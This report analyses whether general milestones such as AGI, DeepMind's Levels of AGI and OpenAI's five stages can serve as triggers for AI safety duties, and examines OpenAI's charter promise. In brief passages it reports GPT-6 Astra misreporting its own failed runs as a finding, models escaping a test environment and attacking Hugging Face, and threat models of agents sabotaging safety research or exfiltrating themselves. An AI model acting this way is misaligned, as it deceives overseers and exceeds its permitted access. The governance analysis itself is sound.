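# General-capability milestones as triggers for AI governance: AGI, the drop-in remote worker and single capability scores

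## What a general milestone is meant to do as a trigger

A governance trigger is a condition that brings a stated duty, payment, restriction or review into force when an AI system or its developer meets it. Many other laws use such conditions. For example, an American company takes on additional federal duties when it hires its fiftieth employee. In AI, the condition usually concerns what a system can do, and there are two basic designs. A general-capability milestone is met when a system becomes capable enough across a broad range of tasks. The best-known candidate is artificial general intelligence (AGI), very roughly a machine with the all-round ability of a person. A domain-specific threshold is met when a system reaches a certain level of ability in one field, such as cyberattack or biological weapons.

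Suppose a developer promises that when one of its models reaches AGI, it will stop selling access until an independent board approves its safety plan. Its trigger is a general milestone. A rival instead lists two specific capabilities and promises a separate safeguard for each. If a model can coach an untrained person through making a nerve agent, the rival will filter what customers can ask it. If a model can break into a power grid unaided, the rival will keep it on machines with no internet connection.

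Most developers have so far preferred lists of dangerous capabilities. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (2026) recounts that sixteen developers signed safety commitments at a summit in Seoul in 2024, and that companies have since published frameworks that name dangerous capabilities and the safeguards they should trigger. The Carnegie Endowment's *If-Then Commitments for AI Risk Reduction* (2024) gives the general form: if a model has capability X, safeguards Y must be in place. If the safeguards are not ready, the developer delays release or further development.

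### The parts of a trigger

Either design needs five parts: a definition, a measurement, a judge, a consequence and enough lead time.

The milestone's definition determines which systems count. *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) sensibly recommends that several evaluators with the same resources should reach the same verdict on the same model. Some arbitrariness will remain because, as *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) points out, most risks rise continuously while a threshold is a sharp line. The threshold also has to be based on something people can measure, even where they cannot fully measure the risk.

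Measurement is harder than it sounds, because developers mostly run tests that are much easier than the act they fear. A model that cannot answer textbook questions about pathogens will not coach anyone through building a weapon, so a fail is reassuring. A pass proves little. Karnofsky (2024), in *A Sketch of Potential Tripwire Capabilities for AI*, therefore proposes "limit evals", the hardest tests that anyone could in principle run. In one of them, amateurs would use the model's advice to carry out a safe laboratory task as difficult as producing the weapon. (Karnofsky is married to the president of Anthropic, one of the companies whose thresholds he discusses, and discloses it.)

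Someone then has to decide from the results whether the system meets the condition. If the developer decides, it determines whether its own obligations take effect. Aguilera Briones (2026), in *Definitional alignment before capability alignment*, compares this to a safety standard written by the firm it regulates, which is suspect whatever its technical merits. The paper proposes auditing each definition of AGI for who wrote it, who gains from the verdict, who certifies it and who may revise it.

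The consequence is what the trigger brings into force, and it can be vague even when the definition is clear. In 2024 OpenAI and Anthropic attached specific safeguards to specific capability levels. Google DeepMind listed levels and safeguards but left the choice of safeguards for each level to case-by-case judgement, as the Carnegie Endowment noted.

Lead time is the interval between a trigger firing and the danger it should precede, and it is negative if the trigger fires after the danger appears. Security strong enough to keep a foreign state from stealing a model may take a long time to build, so a trigger that fires on the day the danger appears is not much use. The usual fix is a buffer, where the duty begins when tests suggest that the capability is near. A buffer fails if nobody tests in time, and people often learn what a system can do only after its training or release. *Domestic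 frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) gives that as a reason to regulate by the computing power used in training rather than by capability.

### Diffuse risks

Lists work well for dangers that centre on a recognisable task. For example, evaluators can run a test that comes close to measuring whether a model would help amateurs make nerve agents. Diffuse risks arise through many routes at once, so they have no such task to test. The standard examples are loss of human control over AI systems and the rapid automation of AI research.

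*Bare Minimum Mitigations for Autonomous AI Development* (2025) describes some of the ways automated AI research could lead to harm. Competition pushes companies to hand most of their software research to AI agents. People then oversee less of the work, and accidents, misuse and misalignment (AI systems pursuing aims that their developers did not intend) become harder to spot. Agents might sabotage safety research or run unauthorised systems inside the company. Capabilities may also rise faster than anyone can prepare for. No single test would show when all this had begun. *Two Types of AI Existential Risk* (2024) similarly criticises the usual picture of AI catastrophe as one sudden, decisive event, because it leaves out harm that accumulates.

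Karnofsky's own list shows how hard it is to keep general ability out. Five of his six tripwires concern fairly specific harms: two cover chemical and biological weapons, two cyberattack and one mass persuasion. The sixth is AI that can do the work of a top company's main research teams at similar cost, or that speeds up AI progress dramatically compared with 2022–2024. He includes it partly because of a feedback loop. The top teams then had at most a few hundred researchers and engineers each, and AI stand-ins could add the equivalent of hundreds of thousands.

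But he also uses skill at AI research as a proxy for dangers he cannot list. Developers work hardest at making their models good at AI research, so he expects that skill to appear before skill at research in fields such as robotics or surveillance. He mentions planning, coordination and evasion of oversight only near the end of his paper, as possible further tripwires for general capabilities. Similar reasoning supports watching for general ability itself. A policy writer who cannot name the task that will signal danger can at least guess that the danger will come from a system about as capable as a person.

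### What people mean by AGI

"About as capable as a person" has no agreed meaning. Aguilera Briones notes that a survey two decades ago collected more than seventy definitions of intelligence. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems for dangerous abilities, quotes a 1997 definition of AGI, written in the context of international security, that covers systems able to take over essentially any industrial or military operation that needs human intelligence. Most definitions now in use fall into three families.

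One family of milestones requires human-level performance across many tasks. It includes Google DeepMind's 2023 scale, Levels of AGI, and *A Definition of AGI* (2025), which tests cognitive abilities against those of a well-educated adult and deliberately leaves out economic effects. Their weak point is the choice of which humans to compare against. *Pathways to AGI* (2026) observes that company definitions don't specify whether the comparison is with the best person at each task, a random person or an average one. *The Relativity of AGI* (2026) argues that "human-level" has no fixed reference point, because people differ in schooling, culture and access to tools, and nobody has settled which tasks to count or how to add them up.

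Another family of definitions is based on economic output. The best-known is in OpenAI's 2018 charter, which defines AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". Lawyers could dispute nearly every word. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) flags "most" and the question of which work counts. "Highly autonomous" is also ambiguous. A system that drafts contracts better than any solicitor, but needs a solicitor to tell it which contract to draft, might or might not qualify.

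The remaining family is based on the ability to learn new skills. The AI researcher François Chollet defines intelligence as the efficiency with which a system acquires skills it did not have, so high marks on a familiar exam are little evidence of intelligence. His ARC-AGI puzzles are meant to measure this efficiency with unfamiliar problems. The best entry in the 2025 competition solved 24% of the private set. In September 2026 the ARC Prize organisation reported that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 63% on a later version, ARC-AGI-3, and 99% with different software around the model. Marcus (2026), in *Hot take on GPT-6 Astra*, relays those figures and calls the result impressive, but denies that it proves AGI.

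The same system can therefore count as AGI under one definition and not under another. Aguilera Briones tested the claim that current systems are AGI because they beat a well-educated adult at many cognitive tasks against a finer set of definitions, using evidence from 2024 and 2025. The claim held only under a performance-based definition. It did not hold under the psychometric and skill-learning definitions, and the economic one could not be applied without data on AI replacing workers. One person did all the scoring and models have improved a great deal since, so the individual results deserve little weight, but the disagreement between them is harder to dismiss. Forecasts also vary with the definition. In the expert surveys that the paper cites, the median date for machines that do every task better and more cheaply than human workers was 2047, while the median for the full automation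 of labour, which sounds like nearly the same event, was 2116.

### Jaggedness

Even if everyone agreed on a definition, AI ability would still be jagged, meaning that a system exceeds experts at some tasks and fails at others that people find easy.

In the Google DeepMind paper *Characterizing Model Jaggedness Supports Safety and Usability*, Morris, Altman and colleagues (2026) propose a measure of jaggedness. For each task they compute z = (x − μ)/σ, where x is the model's score and μ and σ are the human average and standard deviation. They cap extreme z values, for instance at ±3. The jaggedness index is the standard deviation of the z values across tasks, so a system that is equally good, or equally bad, at everything scores zero.

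In the paper's worked example, Gemini 2.5 Pro, a Google model from 2025, scores 1.99 standard deviations above human experts at competition mathematics and 1.02 below the human average at visual puzzles. Its mean is 0.49, somewhat better than human, which describes neither result. Its index is 1.50. The later Gemini 3 Pro has a mean of 1.38 and an index of 0.91, which indicates more even performance. Two tasks are far too few to characterise a model, and the paper offers them only as an illustration, but an average over two hundred tasks can hide a weakness in the same way.

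Models from late 2026 are jagged in less obvious places. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, gave leading models its own staff's work. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra, running a pilot experiment, set the tested models' output limit so low that 22% of runs could return no answer, then presented the failures as a key finding about those models. In *Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI*, Mollick (2026) asked Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 to rebuild a famously hard literature course that W. H. Auden taught in 1941. The model produced a site covering 35 major works, with annotations from Auden's own scholarship, and Mollick found no major errors. But the first version was joyless, the next was a children's game with bells to ring, and the model detected neither problem. *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx* (Kan, Megalaa and colleagues,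 2026) reports that GPT-6.2 Astra came first overall on GDPx, a test of 206 tasks in eleven fields, but did badly at software engineering.

Such examples quickly become outdated. In April 2026, *Governing frontier general-purpose AI in the public sector* listed some forms of counting among leading systems' weaknesses. By June, *Anthropic has caught up to OpenAI in image understanding*, an article in the newsletter Understanding AI, described counting the items in a picture as something models had struggled with "until recently".

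### One milestone or many thresholds

A single milestone is attractive partly because it is simple. Voters and legislators can argue about whether AGI has arrived, but few of them can argue about whether a model raises a mid-sized state's hacking programme to the level of a top intelligence service, which is roughly one of Karnofsky's tripwires. A single milestone is also harder to evade by relabelling. A developer might market a model that writes attack code as a debugging assistant and deny that a cyber threshold covers it, whereas a milestone for broad ability applies whatever the product is for. This advantage is limited, because the developer can still dispute what counts as AGI.

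The better argument for a general milestone is that it could catch some of the dangers that a list of specific capabilities leaves out. Any such list will have gaps, and Karnofsky admits that his is not exhaustive. Morris and colleagues describe a floor of general ability with spikes of special skill above it, and argue that a higher floor makes dangerous spikes more likely. Planning a biological attack, for example, takes both reasoning and domain knowledge, and a narrow skill is rarely enough. Their argument is plausible, but they have no data yet on how this unevenness in ability relates to real-world harm, and they call for research on it.

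Critics of general milestones usually begin with their vagueness, but lists of specific capabilities are often vague too. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* found in September 2026 that threshold definitions in AI are still largely qualitative. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) gave Anthropic 25% for how far it defines its thresholds in numbers. Still, a vague entry on a list can be made more precise. Karnofsky's test, for example, could conceivably be run with amateurs in a laboratory. AGI has no equivalent test, because choosing one means first choosing a family of definitions, and companies have a financial stake in that choice.

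Other critics doubt that there is a scale of general ability on which to mark a milestone. *There is no IQ for AI* traces many disputes about AI safety to an unstated belief that AI will pass through predictable thresholds of intelligence. *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence* (2026) argues that human cognition is not general in any meaningful way, which would make it a poor standard for generality.

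Jaggedness, the unevenness of a system's abilities across areas, is the most serious problem for general milestones as triggers. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) uses general benchmarks to decide which systems auditors should examine, but concedes that a system with unusual training data could be dangerous in one area while scoring poorly overall. Morris and colleagues warn that anyone who tracks only a system's minimum level across tasks may be surprised by its strongest abilities, which could transform society long before that minimum reaches AGI. They want developers and governments to track both.

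### Firing early and firing late

A trigger can fire too late, after the danger has arrived, or too early. A buffer deliberately makes the trigger fire a little early. But if it fires long before the danger exists, a developer holds back a useful product with no gain in safety, and people may ignore the next alarm.

How much each error matters depends on the danger. Karnofsky reserves tripwires for threats with a non-trivial chance of doing more than $100 billion of damage, or a substantial chance of more than $10 billion, because strong safeguards also delay the benefits of AI. A few months of needless caution seems a small loss compared with harm on that scale, but it might not compared with ordinary fraud.

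A general milestone can trigger too early for one danger and too late for another. For example, a model's average ability might pass the human level because it is strong at coding and mathematics, even though it loses its way in long plans. Morris and colleagues suggest that such an uneven system arguably poses less risk of escaping human control, because it needs people to fill its gaps. A milestone based on the average would then trigger too early for loss of control. But the model's coding skill may have made it a capable hacker a year before, so the same milestone would trigger too late for hacking. With a list of separate thresholds, people can move one that is mistimed without changing the rest, but a single milestone can't be adjusted for one danger alone. The timing of any proposed trigger, whether it comes from a company, a contract or a statute, therefore needs checking separately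 for each danger it should precede.

Events in 2026 show how a general milestone can trigger a safeguard too late. Understanding AI reported that when Anthropic released Claude Fable to the public in June, it added a system that detects dangerous requests, such as those for help with hacking or designing a biological weapon, and passes them to a weaker model. Five months later, Mollick judged the newer Fable 5.2 to be "almost" AGI by a fairly modest definition, which is being as good as most human experts at most intellectual tasks that people do on a computer. If Anthropic had waited for AGI in that sense before turning the system on, the system would not be in use yet.

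## Two scales of general ability: Google DeepMind's Levels of AGI and OpenAI's five stages

A trigger based only on whether AGI has arrived cannot take account of Mollick's "almost". A scale with several steps could, and each step could in principle carry a different duty. Google DeepMind and OpenAI have each drawn up such a scale. Google DeepMind's dates from 2023 and rates systems by how well they perform and across how wide a range of tasks. OpenAI's became public in 2024 and lists five kinds of AI, from chatbots to systems that can do the work of an organisation.

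### Six principles and a grid

Morris, Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues (2023) set out Google DeepMind's scale in *Levels of AGI for Operationalizing Progress on the Path to AGI*. The International Conference on Machine Learning published it in 2024 as a position paper, which argues for a way of defining AGI and reports no experiments. The authors compared nine existing definitions of AGI and drew six principles from them.

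"Levels of AGI" proposes that a definition of AGI should depend on what a system can do, regardless of how it does it, so consciousness and humanlike thought are not required. The definition should cover both performance (how well the system does a task) and generality (how many kinds of task it can do). It should require cognitive tasks and "metacognitive" ones, such as learning a new skill or knowing when to ask for help, but it should not require a body. The tests should resemble tasks that people value in real life. A system should qualify once it could do the work, even if nobody has put it to use. The definition should also mark steps toward AGI instead of a single endpoint.

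The principle about potential use matters most for a trigger, because a condition based on what a system could do, rather than on how customers use it, can be met before release.

The resulting grid has one column for narrow systems, which do one task or a bounded set of tasks, and one for general systems, which do a wide range of non-physical tasks. The rows rate performance against people. From Level 2 upwards, the comparison is with adults who have the relevant skill, so a system's English prose is compared only with that of fluent, literate English speakers.

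| Level | Performance | Narrow systems (2023) | General systems (2023) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1: Emerging | Equal to or somewhat better than an unskilled person | Simple rule-based programs | ChatGPT |
| 2: Competent | At least the 50th percentile of skilled adults | Google Assistant, IBM's Watson | None |
| 3: Expert | At least the 90th percentile | Grammarly, the image generator DALL-E 2 | None |
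| 4: Virtuoso | At least the 99th percentile | Deep Blue (chess), AlphaGo (Go) | None |
| 5: Superhuman | Better than everyone | AlphaFold (protein structure), Stockfish (chess) | None |

Level 0 is for work without AI. A system earns a level in the general column by reaching it on most tasks, though it may do far better on some. ChatGPT and its contemporaries wrote short essays and simple code at Level 2, but the authors judged them weaker at most other tasks. They thought Level 2, "Competent AGI", came closest to what many earlier writers had meant by AGI.

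Separating breadth from depth improves on a single scale of intelligence. AlphaFold predicts the shapes of proteins better than any scientist but can do nothing else, so ranking it either above or below ChatGPT on such a scale would make no sense.

### Placing Claude Fable 5.2

Mollick tested Claude Fable 5.2 in late 2026 and said it "almost" met a modest definition of AGI, one that is close to Level 2. That would put the model near the top of Level 1, in the same cell of the grid as ChatGPT in 2023. If that is correct, a single label covers nearly all the progress between the two models.

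That rating may not be correct. One could argue for Level 2 or higher because of the scholarship in the system's version of Auden's course, or against it on the grounds that any competent lecturer would have seen what was wrong with the first two attempts. The grid's rules don't determine which argument is right.

One problem is that *Levels of AGI* does not say precisely what counts as "most" tasks. It says at one point that a system can count as having a given level if it passes the majority of some future AGI test at that level. A few lines later it describes the expected share as very high, though probably not 100%, and gives no figure. A system that passes 70% of the tasks would meet the first standard but hardly the second.

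The share also depends on which tasks are on the list, and the authors deliberately proposed no list. As an invented example, suppose a model matches the median skilled adult on 90% of technical tasks and 40% of tasks that need social judgement. On a list of 100 tasks, it would pass 80 if 80 were technical, 65 if half were technical, and 50, which is no longer a majority, if only 20 were technical.

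"Levels of AGI" recommends that testers keep adding new tasks, since nobody can list everything that a general intelligence might do. It also offers a quicker way to show that a system is not AGI, by finding tasks that people can typically do and the system cannot. A system with uneven abilities can fail in this way and still pass most of the test, so Fable 5.2's admirer and its sceptic could both cite the same page in support of their views.

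The software around a model also complicates its rating. "Levels of AGI" rated DALL-E 2 as Expert because it drew better than most people, but acknowledged that it might be only Competent in practice because most users could not write good prompts for it. The gap can be wide, as GPT-6 Astra's two scores on ARC-AGI-3 showed.

Others have tried to tighten the scheme. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel, as reported in *Defining AI Agents* (2026), object that the grid treats generality as a yes-or-no matter, and they propose five degrees of it. An agent at the fourth degree works successfully across the majority of human cognitive domains, and one at the fifth across all of them. This scale is finer, but it again relies on the imprecise word "majority". *An Operational Kardashev-Style Scale for Autonomous AI* (2025) goes further and sets numerical thresholds. For example, a "self-improving" system must show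 gains in capability per unit of resources for at least seven consecutive days in at least one domain. An inspector could check that, but the numbers are defaults that each field may tighten, and it is hard to see why people would need protection after seven days of improvement in particular.

### Autonomy and risk

Morris, Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues argued that a system's danger depends on how people use it as well as on its ability. They therefore added a separate scale of autonomy. For each level of autonomy, they guessed which level of ability would make it workable and gave examples of the new risks it would bring.

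| Autonomy | Who does what | General level likely to make it workable | Example risks |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0: No AI | People do everything | None | Those that exist already |
| 1: Tool | People stay in full control and automate dull sub-tasks | None needed; a Competent narrow system will do | Loss of skills, disruption of established industries |
| 2: Consultant | AI takes a substantial role, but only when asked | Emerging | Over-trust, radicalisation, targeted manipulation |
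| 3: Collaborator | People and AI work as equals | Competent | Emotional attachment to machines, rapid social change |
| 4: Expert | AI leads, and people guide it or do sub-tasks | Expert | Mass loss of jobs, widespread ennui |
| 5: Agent | AI works with full autonomy | Virtuoso or Superhuman | Misalignment, concentration of power |

People may choose to give a system less autonomy than it could handle. "Levels of AGI" gives the example of a learner or an enthusiast who might want an ordinary car even when self-driving ones work well.

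"Levels of AGI" also links risks to its performance levels. Below Expert, it predicts that most harm would come from human actions such as misuse. Expert AGI would displace workers in one industry after another but make fewer of the plain mistakes that weaker systems make. The paper places many of the existential risks at Virtuoso and Superhuman, where a system that outperforms its operators might deceive them in pursuit of a badly specified goal. The order in which a system acquires skills could also create risk. For example, a system could be dangerous if it became strong at chemical engineering before it became strong at ethical reasoning.

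Safeguards timed by these tables would have come too late for at least one danger, misalignment. *Levels of AGI* matched full autonomy, and the misalignment risk that comes with it, to Virtuoso AGI (Level 4). But *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Shah, Irpan and colleagues, 2025), also from Google DeepMind, discussed AI agents as existing systems while still treating Virtuoso AGI as something to prepare for. It pointed out that a misaligned system could more easily smuggle out a copy of itself if it had tools for scanning networks. A duty to check agents for misalignment that began at Level 4 would not have covered the agents of 2025.

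"Levels of AGI" (2023) partly anticipated this. It noted that general systems would develop unevenly, and that a Level 1 system might reach Level 2 or 3 on some tasks and work with more autonomy there. That unevenness is a reason to look at performance on particular tasks, which a single level for the whole system hides.

### What Google DeepMind has done with the levels

Shah and colleagues chose Level 4 as the level of capability their safety research should prepare for. They renamed it "Exceptional AGI", meaning a system that matches at least the 99th percentile of skilled adults on a wide range of non-physical tasks. They left the novel risks of superintelligence for later work.

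But they used the level only "for illustrative purposes". They explained that different severe harms need different capabilities, so nobody can pinpoint one level at which the various risks will emerge. The company that invented the levels has therefore made a very clear case against using them as a trigger.

The company has also tried to supply the missing tests. *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues, March 2026) divides general intelligence into ten faculties. Eight are basic: perception, generation (producing text, speech or actions), attention, learning, memory, reasoning, metacognition, and executive functions such as planning. The other two, problem solving and social cognition, combine several of these.

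In their three-stage protocol, testers first give the system a broad set of tasks for each faculty, mostly ones it cannot have seen in training. A large sample of people then does the same tasks under the same conditions, with the same tools. Finally, the testers calculate the percentage of those people the system outperforms on each faculty, which gives a profile of ten values.

This approach differs from the 2023 grid in two ways that could change a system's rating. It compares systems with a representative sample of adults who have at least an upper secondary education, whereas the grid used adults skilled at the task. A model might know more chemistry than half of that sample but less than nearly every chemist. The grid also required success on most tasks, but not all, while Burnell and colleagues treat a score below the human median on even one faculty as a significant weakness. A system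 that excels at nine faculties but has poor attention could therefore do badly on the profile despite a high rating on the grid.

They publish profiles of hypothetical systems because many of the tests do not exist yet. They report large gaps in tests of metacognition, attention, learning and social cognition. These gaps are also a problem for the grid, because *Levels of AGI* (2023) singled out metacognition, and above all the ability to learn new skills, as essential to generality. In *Measuring progress toward AGI*, Burnell and Kelly (2026) announced a public competition to build the missing tests.

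Burnell and colleagues do not tie any duty to a particular profile. They warn that cognitive tests cannot replace testing a system where people will use it, and that its propensities, such as its tendency to take risks, need separate evaluation. Even if a model's profile matched an ordinary adult's on all ten faculties, that would not determine whether anyone should release it.

### Where Google's duties come from

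Google sets out its formal safety duties in a different document, the *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), and none of them depends on a level of AGI. Version 3.1, from April 2026, was still the newest edition in late September, according to Rijo's *Google raises security to level 2+ for 3 types of dangerous AI* (2026).

Most of the framework concerns "critical capability levels". Google identifies the main foreseeable ways a model could lead to severe harm and sets each level at the minimum ability the model would need for one of them. Three of the five levels cover misuse: help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear attacks, help with cyberattacks, and large-scale manipulation. The other two cover AI research, one for models that have substantially accelerated AI progress and one for models that can fully automate the work of any Google team that improves AI capabilities, at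 about the same cost. Google also tracks two lower thresholds, one for help with weapons that could cause significant but not severe harm, and one for stealth and situational awareness (roughly, a model's ability to understand its surroundings and evade basic oversight).

Before Google releases a model that has reached one of the five critical levels, an internal governance body must have a safety case, a structured argument that the risk is low enough, and must find the remaining risk acceptable. Google also recommends a level of security against theft for each threshold, with the strictest for models that can automate research teams. A model that reaches none of the seven thresholds counts as an acceptable risk for further development and release. Taken literally, this would include a model at Level 4 on the grid.

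General ability does have two minor roles in deciding which models Google examines. It helps determine which models the framework covers, since a "frontier" model is one whose general capabilities are close to or exceed those of Google's other models. Google may also repeat its tests for specific dangers when a new version of a model does much better on general benchmarks. What happens after a model is examined depends on the thresholds for those dangers.

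The thresholds for stealth and for AI research cover diffuse risks, where a general milestone should be most useful, but Google split these risks into narrower abilities. The thresholds are still rather vague. "Substantially accelerating from historical rates" gives no number, and a model meets the condition only after the acceleration has happened. Google sets alert thresholds slightly earlier to compensate. It also decides for itself when a model has crossed one, and the commentary *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1* criticises the framework for relying on internal judgement with limited external accountability.

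### OpenAI's five stages

OpenAI showed its own scale to employees at a meeting on 9 July 2024, and Bloomberg reported it two days later. Axios' *OpenAI nears "reasoning"-capable AI* (2024) quotes the internal document. The first stage is chatbots, "AI with conversational language". The second is reasoners, capable of "human-level problem-solving", and the third is agents, "systems that can take actions". The fourth is innovators, which can "aid in invention", and the fifth is organisations, meaning AI that can do the work of an organisation.

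OpenAI put itself at the first stage and close to the second, according to the payments news site PYMNTS. Quartz adds that OpenAI's leaders showed staff a research project with GPT-4 as evidence of human-like reasoning. On 23 July OpenAI called the levels "a work in progress" and promised more soon, in a short message quoted in Fanatical Futurist's *AI and intelligence* (2024). The cryptocurrency news site ForkLog reported that the company might adjust the levels over time. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, spoke of an "AGI era" in September 2026, but the remarks quoted in Siegler's *OpenAI's AGI Eras Tour* (2026) did not mention a stage.

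News accounts of the definitions differ in ways that would matter in a contract. PYMNTS describes the second stage as a system that solves problems as well as a person with a doctorate, while Quartz describes it as one that does basic problem-solving at the level of such a person without tools, which is much easier. PYMNTS describes the fourth stage as AI that can develop innovations, but the internal document requires only that it "aid in invention". A chatbot that gives a chemist one useful suggestion meets that wording, as did AlphaFold when biologists used it in 2021, before ChatGPT existed.

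Unlike Google DeepMind's grid, OpenAI's stages don't separate breadth from depth. Reasoners are distinguished by the quality of their thinking, agents by how long they can work alone (several days, according to PYMNTS), and organisations by the amount of work they can do. These abilities may not arrive in the listed order, so a system could help with inventions before it could be trusted to work alone for a few hours.

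It is also unclear which stage is AGI, a question Goldman (2024) raised in *OpenAI announced a new scale to track AI progress*, since OpenAI's charter defines AGI by economically valuable work and the stages do not. The last stage, AI that can do the work of a whole organisation, seems too late because no single person can do that. The answer matters somewhat because the charter's promise to stop competing with a rival and assist it depends on AGI, and OpenAI's board decides when AGI has arrived.

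The published definitions include no safeguards for any stage. OpenAI sets out its safeguards in its Preparedness Framework, one of twelve company policies that METR compares in *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*. Those policies base their thresholds on specific capabilities. *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (Constantin, 2026) reports that OpenAI's leaders proposed safeguards before each step up in capability in November 2026, but that proposal concerns AI already smarter than people.

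### Could either scale become a trigger?

Both scales help people discuss progress. "Competent AGI" is more informative than "AGI", and most people can picture the difference between a chatbot and an agent. But the scales lack most of what a trigger needs. Google DeepMind's grid has percentiles but no agreed test to produce them, and OpenAI's stages have neither percentiles nor a test. Burnell and colleagues want an independent third party to audit both the tasks and the results, which is a sensible start on deciding who judges, but they don't name one. OpenAI placed itself on its own scale. Neither company has promised to do anything when a system reaches a given step.

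A government could attach a consequence to a level, for instance by requiring a licence for any system at Level 3. It would then have to choose the tasks, the share a system must pass and the comparison group. "Levels of AGI" (2023) called for wider discussion or further research on these points. Developers would contest each choice, because each could move their product up or down a level.

The narrow column would be easier to use. "Expert at virology" has an obvious comparison group, virologists, who could probably agree on a list of tasks. "Levels of AGI" suggests adding test items that match the dangerous capabilities in Anthropic's safety policy, so that points on the grid would correspond to particular risks and safeguards. But a rule that requires safeguards once a model is expert at virology is a domain-specific threshold, and it would work just as well without the rest of the grid.

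## Promises that take effect near AGI: OpenAI's charter and the windfall clause

OpenAI attached no duties to its five stages, but its charter, first published in April 2018 (Willison, 2026), already included one promise that depends on AGI. The company worried that the last stretch before AGI would become a race with no time for safety precautions, so it promised to stop competing with and start assisting any "value-aligned, safety-conscious project" that came close to building AGI first.

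In 2020 a group of researchers proposed the windfall clause. An AI company that signed it would commit to giving away part of its profits if they became enormous. An accountant could work out what the company owes, whereas OpenAI's promise depends on somebody's judgement of how near AGI is.

### The charter's conditions

The idea behind OpenAI's promise is sensible. Two laboratories in a close race each have a reason to skimp on testing, and if one drops out, the other can slow down without falling behind. OpenAI also meant the promise to take effect before AGI exists, which would allow some lead time. But it left almost all of the promise's conditions undefined.

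The term "value-aligned" does not specify whose values a project must share. A laboratory might share OpenAI's aim of benefiting all of humanity but think that this requires keeping powerful models away from the public. OpenAI could classify that laboratory as value-aligned or not.

"Safety-conscious" is no easier to apply. Not For Private Gain (2026), a watchdog report signed by five people from two advocacy groups, recounts an incident OpenAI disclosed in July 2026, in which its models escaped from a test environment and attacked the AI platform Hugging Face. Models from Anthropic and Meta had also got into other organisations' systems. After that summer, OpenAI and almost any rival could each find grounds to deny that the other was safety-conscious.

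The charter's example of "close" is that a typical condition might be "a better-than-even chance of success in the next two years". That is a forecast, and people can disagree about forecasts indefinitely. If OpenAI's researchers gave a rival a 40% chance and the rival's own researchers said 60%, OpenAI has named no method for choosing between them. Waiting two years wouldn't settle it either, because events with a 40% chance happen quite often.

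The rival must also come close to building AGI "before we do". If OpenAI thinks it is level or slightly ahead, it can conclude that no rival meets this condition. Laboratories are most likely to think this in a tight race, which is the situation the promise was meant for.

Finally, OpenAI did not explain what stopping or assisting would involve. It might halt the training of new models, or it might only share safety research and go on selling ChatGPT. The charter leaves the specifics to case-by-case agreements, so the rival would have to agree too. Agreements between competitors about who will compete are legally risky. Stan (2026), in *The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit*, reports that four consumers have sued OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and SpaceXAI under America's main antitrust law, alleging that the companies agreed to slow AI down. The plaintiffs based their complaint on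 public statements, and a signed agreement to stop competing would be much stronger evidence.

### Has a rival already come close?

On OpenAI's own forecasts, a leading rival would very likely have at least even odds of reaching AGI within two years. Not For Private Gain cites a 2026 interview in which Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, predicted that by the end of the year OpenAI would be running something internally that he would call AGI. If he is right, a rival a year behind would probably get there within two years. Anthropic does not seem to be that far behind. Mollick judged its Fable 5.2 to be "almost" AGI, though by a less demanding definition than the charter's.

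OpenAI could answer that it expects to reach AGI first. Not For Private Gain asks OpenAI to confirm that it is still committed to the promise and to describe what it has done to prepare. It does not argue that any rival has met the condition.

So far the two companies have behaved like ordinary competitors. In February 2026 Anthropic refused to give the US government unrestricted military use of its AI, and OpenAI then signed a deal with the Department of War to fill the gap, according to *OpenAI just changed its principles. Here's what's changing* (Desmarais, 2026).

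### Who decides, and whether the promise still stands

OpenAI's charter doesn't say who decides when its promise applies, so the decision falls to whoever controls the company, and the rules for those people have changed. *What OpenAI told California's Attorney General* points out that, under the old structure, the for-profit arm's operating agreement put the charter's principles above any obligation to make a profit. Directors who put revenue ahead of the promise would have been breaking the company's own rules.

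In October 2025 OpenAI turned its for-profit arm into a public benefit corporation, a type of company that must consider interests beyond its shareholders'. This duty is loose because the board decides how to weigh those interests (Claims Journal, 2026). An ordinary company of this type would have had no obligation to keep the promise. But the attorneys general of California and Delaware allowed the change only after OpenAI made twenty concessions, including adopting the charter as the principles for carrying out its mission. Not For Private Gain's comparison of the old and new structures lists the promise as surviving, with the attorneys general overseeing compliance with the concessions. A rival that wanted OpenAI's help would probably have to persuade one of the attorneys general to act.

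Even then, a lot would depend on whether stepping aside for a rival counted as a safety decision or a business decision. On safety and security matters, OpenAI's directors must consider only the mission and not stockholders' financial interests, but Fortune (2026) notes that the company's articles of incorporation do not define those matters. If stepping aside were a business decision, the directors could weigh investors' losses, which would be huge.

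OpenAI's more recent statements leave out the promise. In April, Altman (2026) set out five principles in *Our principles*. He expected only "periods" of collaboration with governments and "other AGI efforts" to solve serious problems before going further. In June, OpenAI (2026) said the same five principles guide its work. Desmarais took the omission to mean that OpenAI will no longer step aside.

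That reading goes too far. Altman also promised to be transparent about when and why the company's principles change, and OpenAI has not announced dropping this one. Not For Private Gain found the promise still on OpenAI's website in September 2026, and nobody has reported its removal since. So it still stands in December 2026, at least formally. But OpenAI has given little indication of how it regards the promise, and other laboratories would be unwise to plan around it.

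### How the windfall clause works

O'Keefe, Cihon and colleagues (2020) wrote *The Windfall Clause* out of a different worry, that a few companies might capture most of the wealth from AI while large numbers of people lost their work. They wrote it for the Centre for the Governance of AI, then at Oxford. OpenAI was one of their funders, and O'Keefe gave an OpenAI email address. Under their proposal, a company would sign while such wealth still looks remote and owe large sums only if the wealth materializes. The money would go to benefit humanity broadly, through a body whose design they only sketch.

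What a company owes depends on its annual profit before tax as a share of gross world product, the total output of the world economy. The rates work like income tax brackets, so each applies only to the slice of profit that falls within it. The authors offer this schedule as an illustration:

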